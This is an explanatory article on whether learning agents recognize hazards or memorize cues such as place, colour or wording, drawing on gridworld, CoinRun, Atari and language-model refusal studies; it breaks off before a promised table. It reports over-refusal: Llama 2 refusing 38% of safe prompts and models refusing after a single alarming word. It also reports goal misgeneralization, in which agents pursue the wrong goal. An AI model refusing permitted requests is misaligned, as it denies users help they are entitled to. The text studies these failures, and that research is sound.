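# Telling whether a model learned what a hazard is or memorized where hazards appear

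## The question, and why training scores cannot answer it

Machine-learning systems learn from examples to avoid harm. A game-playing program loses points for stepping into lava until it stops doing so. A chatbot's developers train it on dangerous requests paired with refusals until it also refuses new dangerous requests. In both cases, the system may have learned to respond to the hazard itself, or to something that accompanied the hazard in training, such as a place, a colour, a word or a turn of phrase. The difference shows only when conditions change from those of training, and by then the system may be in use.

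Suppose an agent (a program that chooses actions) starts in the bottom-left corner of a five-by-five grid and must reach a goal in the bottom-right corner, moving one cell at a time. In every training episode (a single run of the game), red lava fills the middle cell of the bottom row. Stepping on it ends the episode with a penalty. After enough practice, the agent goes up one row, across, and down again, which takes six moves instead of the four needed to go straight.

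At least three rules produce that route: the place rule (never enter the middle cell of the bottom row), the colour rule (never enter a red cell) and the harm rule (never enter a cell that ends the episode badly). In the training grid, all three forbid the same single cell, so an agent following any of them scores 100%. Another million episodes on that grid would not show which rule the agent follows, because the rules forbid different cells only once the grid changes.

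| Rule the agent follows | Lava moves up one cell | Lava turns blue | A grey pit opens just above the lava |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place rule | Walks into the lava | Safe | Falls into the pit |
| Colour rule | Safe | Walks into the lava | Falls into the pit |
| Harm rule | Safe | Safe | Safe |

The place rule gets the blue lava right only because the lava is where it always was. The bottom row of the table also somewhat overstates how well the harm rule would do, because the agent has to judge a cell from what the grid shows before stepping on it and finding out whether it ends the episode badly. If colour was the only thing that ever marked the lava, even an agent that understood danger perfectly would walk onto the blue cell once. A fair recolouring test has to leave some other sign in place, such as a texture or the sight of another piece burning up there.

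The lava's new position also matters. If the lava is moved to a top corner, off every sensible route, an agent with the place rule still takes its six-move detour and arrives unharmed. The rules would then lead to the same number of lava deaths, and only the needless detour would distinguish them.

Place and colour are surface cues here, which means they accompany a hazard but don't make it harmful. Avoidance that depends on such a cue is memorized avoidance. A hazard concept is an internal distinction that tracks the hazard itself and still guides avoidance when the hazard's place, look or wording changes. A distinguishing case is a situation where responding to the hazard and responding to the cue lead to different actions. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines this idea formally for game levels.

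The word "concept" here refers to what a system does and what it computes on the way, and implies nothing about experience or understanding. Similarly, in *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) treat behaviour as consistent with a goal if one can view it as performing the corresponding task well, whether or not the system represents the goal or "desires" it. Having a hazard concept requires slightly more, because the system must also make an internal distinction that somebody could in principle find.

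### Why a held-out score does not help

Machine learning researchers usually guard against memorization by setting aside a random part of the data, training on the rest, and testing on the part they set aside. This detects a model that has merely stored individual training examples, but not one that relies on a cue running through all the data, because the test portion contains the cue too.

In a toy example from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a plain three-layer network to tell pictures of stars from moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but guessed at random once location no longer matched shape. At least three rules fit the original pictures: go by shape, go by location, or count white pixels,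 since the moons were smaller. No test from the same mix of pictures can show which rule a network uses. Finding out requires an out-of-distribution test, one drawn from a different mix of situations than the training data.

Which rule a network learns then depends on factors other than the data. One is the network's design. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which processes every part of an image in the same way, could not have taken the location shortcut. Another is chance, because training starts from random numbers. Shah and colleagues point out that two settings of the same network can both do well in training but differ in the test. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) documents the same problem in practical systems, from medical imaging to genomics, where a single training procedure could produce many models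 with equally strong held-out scores and very different behaviour in deployment. A high score is still useful because it rules out incompetence under familiar conditions, but different rules can earn the same score, so it does not show which one the network learned.

### The lava world of 2017

The lava example belongs to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. At each step the agent observes the state of the game, takes an action and receives a reward, which is simply a number. Its policy is the rule, possibly a probabilistic one, that turns states into actions, and training adjusts the policy so as to raise the total reward. Many agents also learn a value function, an estimate of the reward still to come from a given state s:

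V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀ is the reward for the next move, r₁ the reward for the move after it, and so on; E is the average over possible outcomes, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. Suppose the reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for other safe moves, and γ is 0.9. The starting cell in the example is six moves from the goal by the safe route, so its value is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. We can't tell from these values alone whether the agent has learned to avoid lava or just one particular cell, because both rules give the same estimates everywhere the agent has been.

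Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) published an early version of this problem in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, which presents a set of small test games from DeepMind. One of them, the lava world, tests "distributional shift". The agent must reach a goal past a lake of lava by crossing a "bridge" of safe cells. The bridge stays in one place during training, but in the test it is randomly placed one cell higher or lower. Reaching the goal earns 50 points, each step loses 1, and an episode ends after at most 100 steps. In a blog post on the same work, *Specifying AI safety problems in simple environments*, Leike, Krakovna and Orseau (2017) explain that the shortest path in training runs right beside the lava, and that in the test the lava has shifted into the next row and blocks that path.

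The researchers trained two then-recent algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps on only the training layout. In the test layout, Rainbow averaged −72.5 points and A2C averaged −78.5. Agents ran straight at the lava or bumped into the same wall for the whole episode.

Those averages don't distinguish between two quite different outcomes. An agent that spends all 100 steps against a wall scores −100. One that dies early in the lava scores around −55, judging by one episode in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026), which reran the games with language models as the players. Averages in the minus seventies are roughly what a mixture of the two would produce, so the scores alone do not show how often the agents entered the lava.

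A pass would also not have shown whether the agent had learned to recognize lava or memorized where it was. Leike and colleagues describe two ways of passing. The agent can sense the lava and steer around it, or it can stay as far as possible from where the lava was in training. An agent that kept far enough away could reach the goal without detecting that the lava had moved.

They also deliberately trained on a single layout, because they thought many variants would make the test too much like the training. The failure is less damning than it looks, because with one layout a fixed list of moves earns the full reward and the agent gains nothing by looking at the lava.

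Two years later Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, removed that excuse. They used five-by-five grids with one red lava cell and one green goal, close to the example above, but varied the layout. They counted lava deaths separately from episodes that ran out of time. Agents could play their training grids perfectly and still die on new ones, and a standard agent did so even after training on 1,000 grids. OATML, the Oxford research group behind the experiment, compares the lava to a hot oven, which is dangerous to touch even in a room one has never entered.

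### The same question for a language model

A language model is a neural network that continues a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. As it reads, each layer of the network computes a long list of numbers for each token, called the hidden state, and later layers use these lists to work out the next token. Without safeguards, such a model will readily answer dangerous requests. Developers therefore fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, using harmful requests paired with refusals. This is called refusal training. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, used only 256 harmful requests with refusals, mixed with 1,024 ordinary instructions and answers, to fine-tune models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions.

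Suppose a model refuses the question "How do I kill a Python process?", which asks how to stop a running program. The harm in a request corresponds to the lava, and the word "kill" to its red colour. If "kill" appeared in refusal training mostly in requests to hurt someone, a rule against the word and a rule against the harm would earn the same score there. In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) suspected that training data like this had taught Meta's Llama 2 to react to such words. With its original instructions, Llama 2 fully complied with none of their 200 unsafe prompts but fully refused 38% of their 250 safe ones. They could not check their explanation because Meta had not published the training data.

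Kim and Kim came closer to a controlled comparison. They trained two copies of Llama-3.1-8B on the same harmful requests. One copy learned to reply with a stock refusal sentence followed by an explanation of the danger, and the other with the explanation alone. Both copies complied with 2% of the requests in one standard harmful set, though on a second set the explanation-only copy complied with 6% and the other with 2%. On harmless questions with alarming wording, the explanation-only copy answered 71% and the other 39%, a difference that the first harmful set did not reveal. Models are also still sensitive to single words. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) appended one unrelated harm word to requests that eight open models had all answered before, which raised refusal by 10 to 49 percentage points across the models.

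### Three failures that look alike

An agent that ends up in the lava may have followed a cue, failed to see the hazard, or seen it and lacked the skill to avoid it.

Çağatan and Zhao report a likely case of models failing to recognize a hazard. In a game set on an island, the smaller models they trained headed for the water, apparently mistaking it for the goal, perhaps because reaching either one ends the episode. But the reward also pushed them toward the water, because each extra step lost a point and a quick death therefore scored higher than a long aimless walk.

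In the lava world, one model clearly failed for lack of skill. The players saw the grid as text, with the letter L for lava. In one episode, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini identified the lava correctly and moved along beneath it, but it miscounted its column, concluded that it had reached the gap, and stepped up into a lava cell. In another episode, it went around the lava and reached the goal in ten steps. It averaged about −34 over all its episodes, where a good player gets about 40, but that average doesn't show that the model had not learned what lava is.

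Shah and colleagues give an example of cue-following in an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order in a world where an expert partner showed the way. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck and did nothing coherent. When they instead replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent avoided every obstacle and followed that partner, despite repeated penalties. It had kept its skills but used them to pursue the wrong goal. The researchers count a failure as this second kind only if the system is capable of the intended task in the new setting. They provisionally propose testing this by checking whether a little extra tuning is enough to produce the right behaviour.

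That requirement suggests checking first that the system can report the hazard, then that it can avoid it when that takes one easy move, and only then testing it in a distinguishing case. Llama 2 partly passes the first check. Röttger and colleagues found that when asked about violence in video games and similar safe settings, it mostly recognised the setting but refused anyway, so those refusals are hard to attribute to a misreading.

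### Four kinds of evidence

Researchers look for the difference in four main ways. Many use more than one, and they disagree about how much each result proves. The first way is procedural randomization, in which a program generates levels with randomly varied features and researchers count how often the agent avoids hazards on levels it has never seen. The second is the counterfactual edit, in which researchers change one feature of a situation, such as the colour of the lava or the verb in a request, and keep everything else fixed to see whether the behaviour changes. The third is to look inside the network with probes and steering. Probes are simple classifiers trained on the network's internal activations to test what those activations encode, while steering adds a chosen vector to the activations to see how behaviour changes. The fourth is to leave a whole type of hazard out of training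 and use it only for testing, as with the grey pit in the lava grid.

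## First view: avoiding hazards on unseen randomized levels is the evidence

An agent that has memorized where the lava was can use that knowledge only while the lava stays there. Suppose a program generates a new five-by-five grid for every episode. The agent's starting corner and the goal's corner stay the same, and the lava is equally likely to fill any of the other 23 cells. An agent that avoids the lava on grids it has never seen must be locating the lava from the picture in front of it, and on the first view this is good evidence that the agent recognizes the hazard. Because no memorized list of positions helps when the lava moves at random, the tester doesn't have to guess which positions the agent might have memorized or look inside the network.

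The argument needs a lot of grids because an agent that ignores lava often survives by luck. If it runs straight along the bottom row, it passes through three cells on its way to the goal, so it dies on 3 grids in 23, or 13%. The place-rule agent from the previous section dies on 22% of grids because its six-move detour crosses five cells. Surviving 87% of new grids is therefore no sign of recognition, but surviving 50 in a row would be, because the agent that ignores lava does that less than once in a thousand attempts ((20/23)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.0009).

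### From generator to score

The tester starts with a level generator, a program that builds a level from a number called a seed. The same seed always gives the same level, so the tester can use millions of different levels and still repeat any one of them exactly. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) describes such a generator, built for a game called CoinRun. A character starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right, avoiding fixed and moving obstacles that kill it on contact. The only reward comes from the coin. For each level, the generator picks a difficulty from 1 to 3, which influences how many sections the level has, how long and high they are, and how often obstacles appear.

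Next, the tester divides up the seeds. The agent practises on levels from one set and takes the test on levels from the other, and its network stays frozen during the test. Because both sets come from the same generator, the test levels are new but of a familiar kind. The tester then compares the scores:

gap = training score − test score

A large gap between training and test scores means that much of the agent's training performance depended on the particular levels it trained on. A small gap is harder to interpret because an agent that plays badly everywhere also has one, so the test score matters too.

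The last step is to separate deaths from episodes that ran out of time, because a completion score, like the lava-world averages, combines them. An agent may also fail to finish a level because the level is impossible. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) introduces Procgen, a set of games with generated levels, and says that more than 99% of the levels are believed to be solvable but that this cannot be guaranteed. A death is better evidence against the agent than an unfinished level, although clumsiness can also cause a death.

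### How many levels close the gap

Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and another agent on an unlimited supply. That agent saw about two million different levels and rarely saw the same one twice. They ran the experiment five times with new training sets and averaged each result over 10,000 episodes.

Agents trained on 100 levels completed 99% of those levels but only 67% of new ones. With the larger of two networks, the completion rate on new levels rose to 85% after training on 1,000 levels, 96% after 4,000 and 98% after 16,000, by which point the gap between training and new levels had nearly closed. The smaller network's gap also shrank to less than two points at 16,000 levels, but it completed only 88% of new levels, and no more than 90% even with an unlimited supply of training levels.

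This was many more levels than earlier research on the problem had used, and some games needed even more. Agents trained on 16,000 randomly generated mazes completed 99% of those mazes and 87% of new ones, and the gap closed only at around 128,000 training mazes. *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021) found the same trend in multiplayer games, where the gap shrank substantially as the number of training levels rose from 1 to 10,000.

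The mazes contained no hazards, so the gap measures dependence on familiar levels in general. Even in CoinRun, a character that hit an obstacle and one that reached the 1,000-step limit both scored zero.

### Lava deaths on new grids

Kenton and colleagues counted those two outcomes separately in their lava grids. Their agent earned 1 point for reaching the goal, lost 1 for entering the lava, and got nothing if 50 steps passed without either. They regarded running out of time as an acceptable failure and entering the lava as an unacceptable one. In one version, called Full, the agent saw the whole grid. In the other, called Reveal, most of the grid started hidden, and the agent uncovered it through a three-by-three window as it moved.

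The standard agent, a deep Q-network, still died on some new grids after training on 1,000. For each action a available in a state s, the network estimates Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking that action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. Agents finished more new grids with the full view than with the partial view, but lava deaths were about equally common in both. Hidden lava is therefore unlikely to have caused the deaths. Even the partial view shows every cell the agent could step into next.

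The lava was red in every grid, so the colour rule alone would have kept the agent safe on all of them. The standard agent's deaths show that it had not reliably learned even that rule. This is probably partly because the network took in the picture as a long list of pixel values. Nothing in its design made it treat red in one corner like red in another, so it may have had to learn about red more or less cell by cell.

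Kenton and colleagues tried several remedies. One was an ensemble, a group of networks that decide together. They trained nine networks independently from different random starting values and averaged their estimates:

Q_average(s, a) = [Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Q₉(s, a)] / 9

Networks trained separately tend to make different mistakes on unfamiliar grids, and averaging their outputs cancels some of those mistakes. In one example from the experiment, one of the nine networks alone would have stepped left into the lava, but the average of all nine gave a different move.

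Another remedy was a "blocker", a second network that predicts whether an action will end in disaster. While training the agent, the researchers recorded each action, the state it was taken in, and whether it led into lava. They trained the blocker on these records afterwards. In the test, the blocker checked the agent's highest-ranked action. If it predicted with enough confidence that the action was fatal, the agent had to try the next-ranked action, and so on. If every action was blocked, the episode ended.

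Most of the remedies reduced lava deaths on new grids, even when there were very few training grids. With more than 100 training grids, an agent with a blocker died less often than the standard agent but also finished fewer grids, possibly because the blocker raised too many false alarms. The researchers argue that this would usually be an acceptable tradeoff in real use.

The blocker is also the part of the experiment closest to the first view's idea of recognition, because it only detects danger. It learned from deaths on the training grids and prevented deaths on new ones, so it can't just have stored a list of places. But a blocker that had learned only to recognize red cells would have done just as well.

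Ensembles helped much less in CoinRun. Kenton and colleagues simplified the game so that lava was the only danger, and trained five agents on each of 10, 25, 50 and 200 levels. Combining the five, by majority vote or by averaging, made little difference to lava deaths except for a slight improvement with 10 training levels. The researchers suspect that timing is the reason. In the grid, the fatal step is the last one, but in CoinRun the character lands in the lava several steps after it jumps and can't save itself in mid-air. The vote therefore has to be right at take-off, when the danger is still some way ahead.

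The group did remain useful as an alarm. Each agent had its own value estimate, and the researchers combined the average μ of the five estimates with their spread σ (the standard deviation) into a single warning score:

U = αμ + βσ

Here α and β are weights the researchers chose, and the agent was meant to call for human help when U crossed a threshold. For agents trained on 10 levels, using the spread along with the average predicted death on the next step better than using the average alone. The benefit was smaller for predictions ten steps ahead and for agents trained on more levels.

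### Does variety make the agent look at the hazard?

The evidence so far consists of scores, and recognition is only inferred from them. A 2020 experiment compared scores with what was happening inside the agents. The researchers trained CoinRun agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels, two agents for each size, and then examined eight features in a middle layer of each network. A feature is a pattern of activity that responds to something in the picture. Two researchers independently judged how easy the features were to interpret, based on whether each one consistently picked out the same kind of object and whether its effect on the agent's value estimate made sense. For example, a buzzsaw should lower the estimate, while background scenery should not affect it.

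The table gives averages over the two agents and, in the last column, over the two raters as well.

| Levels in training set | Training levels completed | New levels completed | Features judged readable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | over 99.9% | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 99.8% | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 99.7% | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 99.6% | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 99.4% | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99.5% | 99% | 85% |
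| 100,000 | 99.5% | 99% | 84% |

The training scores hardly change, and if anything fall slightly, while the other two columns rise. After training on only 100 levels, the two agents completed 62% and 64% of new levels. The value estimate of an agent trained on 100 levels rose smoothly during a level, which suggests that it had memorized how many steps were left. Its features concentrated on irrelevant background objects. On the first view, more varied training levels should prevent this kind of memorization.

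The readability figures are much less reliable than the completion figures. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one rater judged about half of the features readable and the other less than a tenth. The raters did not know how many levels an agent had trained on, but they could partly guess from how smooth the graphs of its value estimates were. They also stopped rating once they thought the trend was clear, which may have exaggerated it. The researchers regard the result as mainly illustrative.

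The researchers proposed a general explanation, the diversity hypothesis, which states that a network will usually develop features people can interpret at a given level of detail, such as whole objects or fine visual patterns, if and only if its training was varied enough at that level. The "only if" half is easier to defend, because when situations vary too little, memorizing works and the network gains nothing from features that would also work elsewhere. The "if" half describes only what often happens, because a feature also has to matter for the task. The researchers call the hypothesis highly unproven, although they found that editing the network to blind it to buzzsaws made the agent run into them more often.

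### What the generator leaves fixed

The words "at that level" are a problem for the first view because CoinRun's generator rearranged the objects but drew them from a small stock of pictures. Accordingly, the model had readable features for whole objects, but the features in its earlier layers, which handle fine visual detail, seemed to be mostly memorized colour combinations that distinguished the few pictures.

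Randomized levels test only the features that the generator varies. In Kenton and colleagues' grids, a cell was red exactly when it was lava, so an agent that avoided red would make the same moves as one that avoided harm on every grid the generator could produce. The agent that avoided red would show no gap between training and test performance and would never die in lava, however many test grids it played. Randomized levels can also keep some spatial relations fixed. CoinRun's lava always lies at the bottom of a gap in the floor, so a character that jumps every gap never has to recognize lava. The coin always sits at the far right, so the character can reach it by learning to go right, until somebody moves the coin.

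The natural reply is to vary those features too. The Procgen version of CoinRun partly does this, since the levels pictured in *On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2022) differ widely in colour theme as well as layout. Cobbe and colleagues had already covered random rectangles of the picture with random colours during training, which raised the score on new levels.

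This reply works only if the variation separates the cue from the harm. If the lava is blue in half of the levels but every red cell is still lava, avoiding red still helps the agent, so some red cells have to be safe. It also isn't obvious in advance how much variety is enough. The 2020 researchers retrained an agent on a version of CoinRun with randomly generated pictures for the objects, and concluded that simple visual shortcuts, such as small arrangements of pixels, could still solve the game.

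A designer also has to think of a cue before varying it. Ning, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Witness*, automated part of that work for puzzles in which a player has to discover a hidden rule for drawing a valid path. For each puzzle, their program takes a list of wrong rules a player might adopt and ensures that each fails on at least one level. It also discards levels that random play or simple strategies can solve. Together, these filters rejected 97% of candidate levels. The puzzles contain no hazards, but the same method would suit a lava game, where the list would include "avoid red" and the program would have to include a level on which that rule fails. A wrong rule missing from the list could still work on every level.

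### Where performance stands

Agents now avoid hazards in new places very reliably when their input already identifies the hazards. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025) trained simulated drivers on recorded traffic scenes and tested them on 10,000 unseen scenes. On average, 99.8% of the drivers in a scene reached their destination, 0.44% collided with something and 0.31% left the road. The collision and off-road rates were nearly the same on the training scenes, at 0.38% and 0.26%.

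The simulator, however, gave each of those drivers a list of nearby road points, with edges labelled as edges, and the positions and speeds of other vehicles, so they did not have to recognize a road edge from its appearance. The test therefore provides strong evidence that they had not memorized places, but much less evidence about whether they could distinguish a hazard from its usual appearance.

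An unseen level can also fail to test recognition if the agent can learn during the test. One task in *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) requires agents to get past unfamiliar obstacles and reduce collisions by learning from earlier ones. Such an agent could do well by quickly memorizing where the new obstacles are. Whether it hits each obstacle on first encounter would be better evidence of recognition than its average number of collisions.

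Learning to avoid hazards is harder from camera images than from distance readings and other measurements. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) compared safe-learning methods on eight tasks with simulated robots. When images replaced the measurements, no method learned anything useful on five of the tasks. Even a method that ignored safety failed on those five, so the difficulty there was in learning the task itself. On the other three, images lowered the rewards and made it harder to keep within the safety limit. *CRAX* concludes that learning safe behaviour from pixels "remains largely unsolved".

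Results from November 2026 on another set of tasks are better. The tasks come from *HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025), which has six games built on the engine of the shooter Doom. Each game has three difficulty levels, and the agent sees only a first-person picture. In Volcanic Venture, the agent collects items among randomly placed patches of lava, which cover 60% of the floor at the easiest level and 80% at the hardest. Each time step on the lava adds one penalty point, and the agent should average below 50 points per episode of 2,100 steps. In Remedy Rush, it must pick up health items and avoid harmful ones, with a limit of five mistakes.

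On the easiest lava level, an ordinary agent that ignored costs spent about 173 steps per episode in lava. Methods designed to keep costs within a limit mostly reduced this to around 50, and the method in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) reduced it to 29. That method adjusts the weight on costs smoothly, whereas a more standard calculation would switch it abruptly between zero and the maximum. It was the only method compared that met the limit in all 18 combinations of game and difficulty, and in six of them it also earned more reward than human players did on average.

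The scores come from the end of training, not from a reserved set of levels. But the games start from a new random arrangement every episode, which resembles the unlimited supply of levels in CoinRun. Cobbe and colleagues considered that a reasonable stand-in for a separate test.

It is harder to tell how well these agents recognize lava, because a limit of 50 steps allows a lot of contact, and an agent that recognizes lava may still cross it to reach an item on the other side. The human players presumably knew what lava was, but they still spent 46 steps in it on the easiest level. They also collected more items than the new agent, 57 compared with 44.

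Hitting very few hazards can also be misleading. On the hardest level of Remedy Rush, an agent trained with one of the older methods picked up only 0.02 harmful items per episode, compared with about four for human players, but it did so by avoiding nearly everything and earned almost no reward. Similarly, when the designers changed the lava game so that touching the lava once ended the episode, an agent that had collected 42 items per episode collected only about one.

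HASARD also tested fixed colours. In a game about collecting weapons, it replaced the ordinary picture with one in which each kind of object always had its own colour. Reward rose by 21% while costs stayed about the same. The simplified picture helped the agent play better on randomized levels by giving it a surface cue that perfectly identified each kind of object.

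## Second view: edit the scene so that hazard and cue come apart

Randomizing levels can't separate a hazard from a cue that appears with it in every level, such as lava's red color. On the second view, even a perfect average score on such levels is therefore weak evidence that the agent has a concept of a hazard. A better test is to build a scene that contains the hazard without the cue, or the cue without the hazard, and observe what the agent does.

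The tester saves a state that the agent reaches in ordinary play, such as standing beside lava, then copies it and changes only one feature of the copy. The frozen network receives both versions, and the tester compares the probabilities it gives to each move. Suppose the network gives a 2% probability to stepping into red lava and a 40% probability to stepping into the same lava when it is blue. The two scenes differ only in colour, so the colour must account for the difference. The tester repeats the comparison on many states because a single one could be atypical.

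The tester can also run both copies to the end of the episode. That shows whether the changed move leads to a death, but the two runs soon diverge, and later differences may have other causes.

Four edits are especially useful in the lava grid:

- Move the lava to another cell on the agent's route. An agent that memorized the old cell walks into the new one.
- Replace the lava with ordinary floor and leave its surroundings alone. An agent that still takes the detour is responding to the place or the surroundings.
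- Recolour the lava but keep its texture. An agent that relied on the colour steps in.
- Put a harmless red tile on the short route. An agent that relied on the colour goes around it.

An evaluator can move or recolour the lava to test whether the agent misses hazards, and remove the lava or add a look-alike to test whether it avoids safe tiles needlessly, which adds only a few moves here. The look-alike must differ from lava in a way the agent has had a chance to learn, because it is sensible to avoid a tile that looks exactly like lava. Researchers test language models with similar edits, changing a few words so that a harmful prompt becomes harmless.

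Holding everything else fixed is hard. Moving the lava, for instance, may also change which route is shortest. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, call an edit "fat-hand" if it unintentionally changes other things that matter. They also warn against painting over pixels, because this may produce a picture that the game never could, and the network's output for it may not mean much. They recommend changing the game's underlying state instead and letting the game draw the picture.

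### Crossing the hazard with the cue

Using two of these edits together gives a crossed design, in which the tester tries every combination of hazard and cue. The table gives illustrative percentages for how often an imaginary agent goes around the tile on its short route.

| Tile on the short route | Red | Not red |
|---|---|---|
| Lava | 98% | 60% |
| Harmless floor | 45% | 5% |

To find the effect of the hazard, the tester compares lava with harmless floor twice, once among red tiles and once among the others, and averages the two differences. The effect of the cue comes from comparing red with not red in the same way:

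hazard effect = [(98 − 45) + (60 − 5)] / 2 = 54 points

cue effect = [(98 − 60) + (45 − 5)] / 2 = 39 points

This agent responds to both the hazard and the cue. A generator that always makes lava red and floor some other colour would produce only two of the four combinations, those with 98% and 5%. The 93-point difference between them is the sum of the two effects, and a randomized test could not show how much each effect contributes. It would also miss the most dangerous figure in the table, the 60%, which means the agent walks into unfamiliar-coloured lava two times in five.

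An interaction is present when the effect of the hazard depends on whether the cue is there too:

interaction = (98 − 45) − (60 − 5) = −2 points

With 100 independent trials of each combination, chance alone would typically move this figure by about 7 points, so −2 is not evidence of an interaction. The hazard and the cue each add about the same amount of avoidance whether or not the other is present.

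A large interaction would change the interpretation. Suppose one agent avoids a tile 98% of the time when it is both lava and red, and 5% of the time otherwise. Its hazard effect and cue effect are each 46.5 points, and its interaction is +93. A second agent avoids a tile 98% of the time when it is lava, red or both, and 5% of the time when it is neither. Its two effects are also 46.5 points each, but its interaction is −93. The first agent walks into nearly all blue lava, whereas the second avoids nearly all of it. Because the hazard and cue effects are the same for both agents, a tester should always publish all four percentages.

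Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, applied a crossed design to an agent that plays Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. A player needs an iron pickaxe to collect a diamond. They took 3,483 states from just before the agent collected its first diamond, and made four versions of each by keeping or removing the diamond and the pickaxe. In 95.6% of the states, the agent's value estimate was highest when both were present. This doesn't prove an interaction by itself, because an estimate that added separate bonuses for the diamond and the pickaxe would also be highest with both.

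Their test with water is more direct. In 98.5% of 9,473 states, visible water raised the value estimate more when the agent had no water left than when its supply was full, with health low in both cases. This interaction matches the rules of the game. However, these tests measured value estimates, which an agent's moves need not follow. The edits were also imperfect. For example, the researchers replaced diamonds with stone, which a player can also mine.

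Before counting deaths, a tester should check that the reward makes the hazard worth avoiding, because otherwise an edit can't test for avoidance. The same agent ended up in lava in 69% of 10,000 episodes, but it lost points when its health fell, while lava ended the episode without a penalty. Just before it entered the lava, its value estimate was negative in about 72% of cases, and it was low on food, water or energy in 99%. Naderi and colleagues conclude that it entered the lava to avoid future losses. They then trained a new agent with a two-point penalty for dying, and it no longer ended its episodes this way.

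### Early edits in Amidar

In an early example of the method, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) built an adjustable copy of the Atari game Amidar for *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The player moves along the lines of a grid, earns points for crossing each line segment for the first time, and dies on touching any of five enemies. Before play began, the researchers made only one kind of change. They removed one to four enemies, shifted one enemy up to 20 steps along its path, added a line segment, marked up to four segments as already crossed, or started the player somewhere else.

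Small changes were enough to ruin the agent's play. In one example, marking one segment as crossed cut the reward by an order of magnitude, even though it left the agent with less to do. Marked segments and new starting places hurt its play most. The agent mostly stood still, and it often died without crossing any segments.

This fits memorization. The enemies followed a fixed schedule and the player always started in the same place, so a fixed list of moves would have been enough, as in the 2017 lava world.

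The researchers also trained separate agents on each kind of edited game to check that it was playable. On four of the five, these agents earned between 74% and 94% of the original agent's reward in the normal game. With enemies removed, they earned only 14%, so a low score on that edit is hard to interpret.

Witty and colleagues used states that the agent could never have reached in training, because an agent may have memorized what to do in any state it could have visited. But the agent did worst in the edited states where activity in the network's last layer differed most from its activity in training states. It may therefore have failed because the scene was unfamiliar, rather than because it followed a particular wrong cue.

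### What Pong agents follow

Pong has a clear example of a misleading cue. The agent moves a paddle up and down to return a ball, and the opponent scores when the agent misses. The opponent's paddle moves toward the height of the ball, so an agent can usually meet the ball by watching the opponent. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found that trained agents rely on this cue. When they hid the opponent but left it active, an agent that had scored highly could no longer catch the ball.

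The agent's importance map did not reveal this problem. An importance map highlights the parts of the screen that most influence the agent's choice. One way to make one is to blur a small patch of the picture and measure how much the network's output changes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) points out that the maps for Pong highlight the ball and both paddles. The paper argues that the agent was using the opponent's paddle to estimate the height of the ball. An observer looking at the map would naturally conclude instead that the agent was attending to everything that matters, because the map identifies which objects have an influence but not what the agent uses them for.

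Atrey and colleagues had found a similar problem in Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Skilled agents were popularly thought to learn to aim at a "tunnel" through the bricks, and importance maps highlighted the tunnel. But when the researchers moved the tunnel by mirroring the bricks, the highlighting did not move with it in the same pattern. They also collected 46 claims about agents that other researchers had based on such maps, and found that only three came with any further experimental evidence.

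### HackAtari

Blüml and colleagues tested many more games with HackAtari, a collection of edited Atari games that Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues had introduced a year earlier, in 2024. By 2025 it contained more than 224 variants of 33 games.

Since the code of the original games is not public, HackAtari changes the console's memory while a game is running. Pong, for example, stores the height of the opponent's paddle in two memory cells. Overwriting one has no effect because the game immediately restores it, but overwriting the other moves the paddle. The LazyEnemy variant holds the opponent's paddle still whenever the ball is heading for the agent. The game still draws the picture, so these edits avoid the trouble with painted-over pixels.

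Many of the variants make a game easier. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo climbs toward her joey while monkeys attack her and throw coconuts. The NoDanger variant removes the monkeys and coconuts. In Freeway, a chicken crosses ten lanes of traffic, and the StoppedCars variant stops all the cars. The reasoning is that if an agent does worse in an easier game, added difficulty can't be the cause.

The main comparison covers 17 games. The paper gives the number of variants as both 30 and 32, and its full list contains 32. The researchers tested six kinds of agent that play from the screen image: DQN (deep Q-network), three methods derived from it, PPO, and IMPALA. Each agent trained only on the original game, for 200 million frames, and then played 30 episodes of each version. Other agents received the objects on the screen in simplified form, such as plain shapes without the background.

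The table shows five of the variants, with the score in the original game followed by the score in the edited one.

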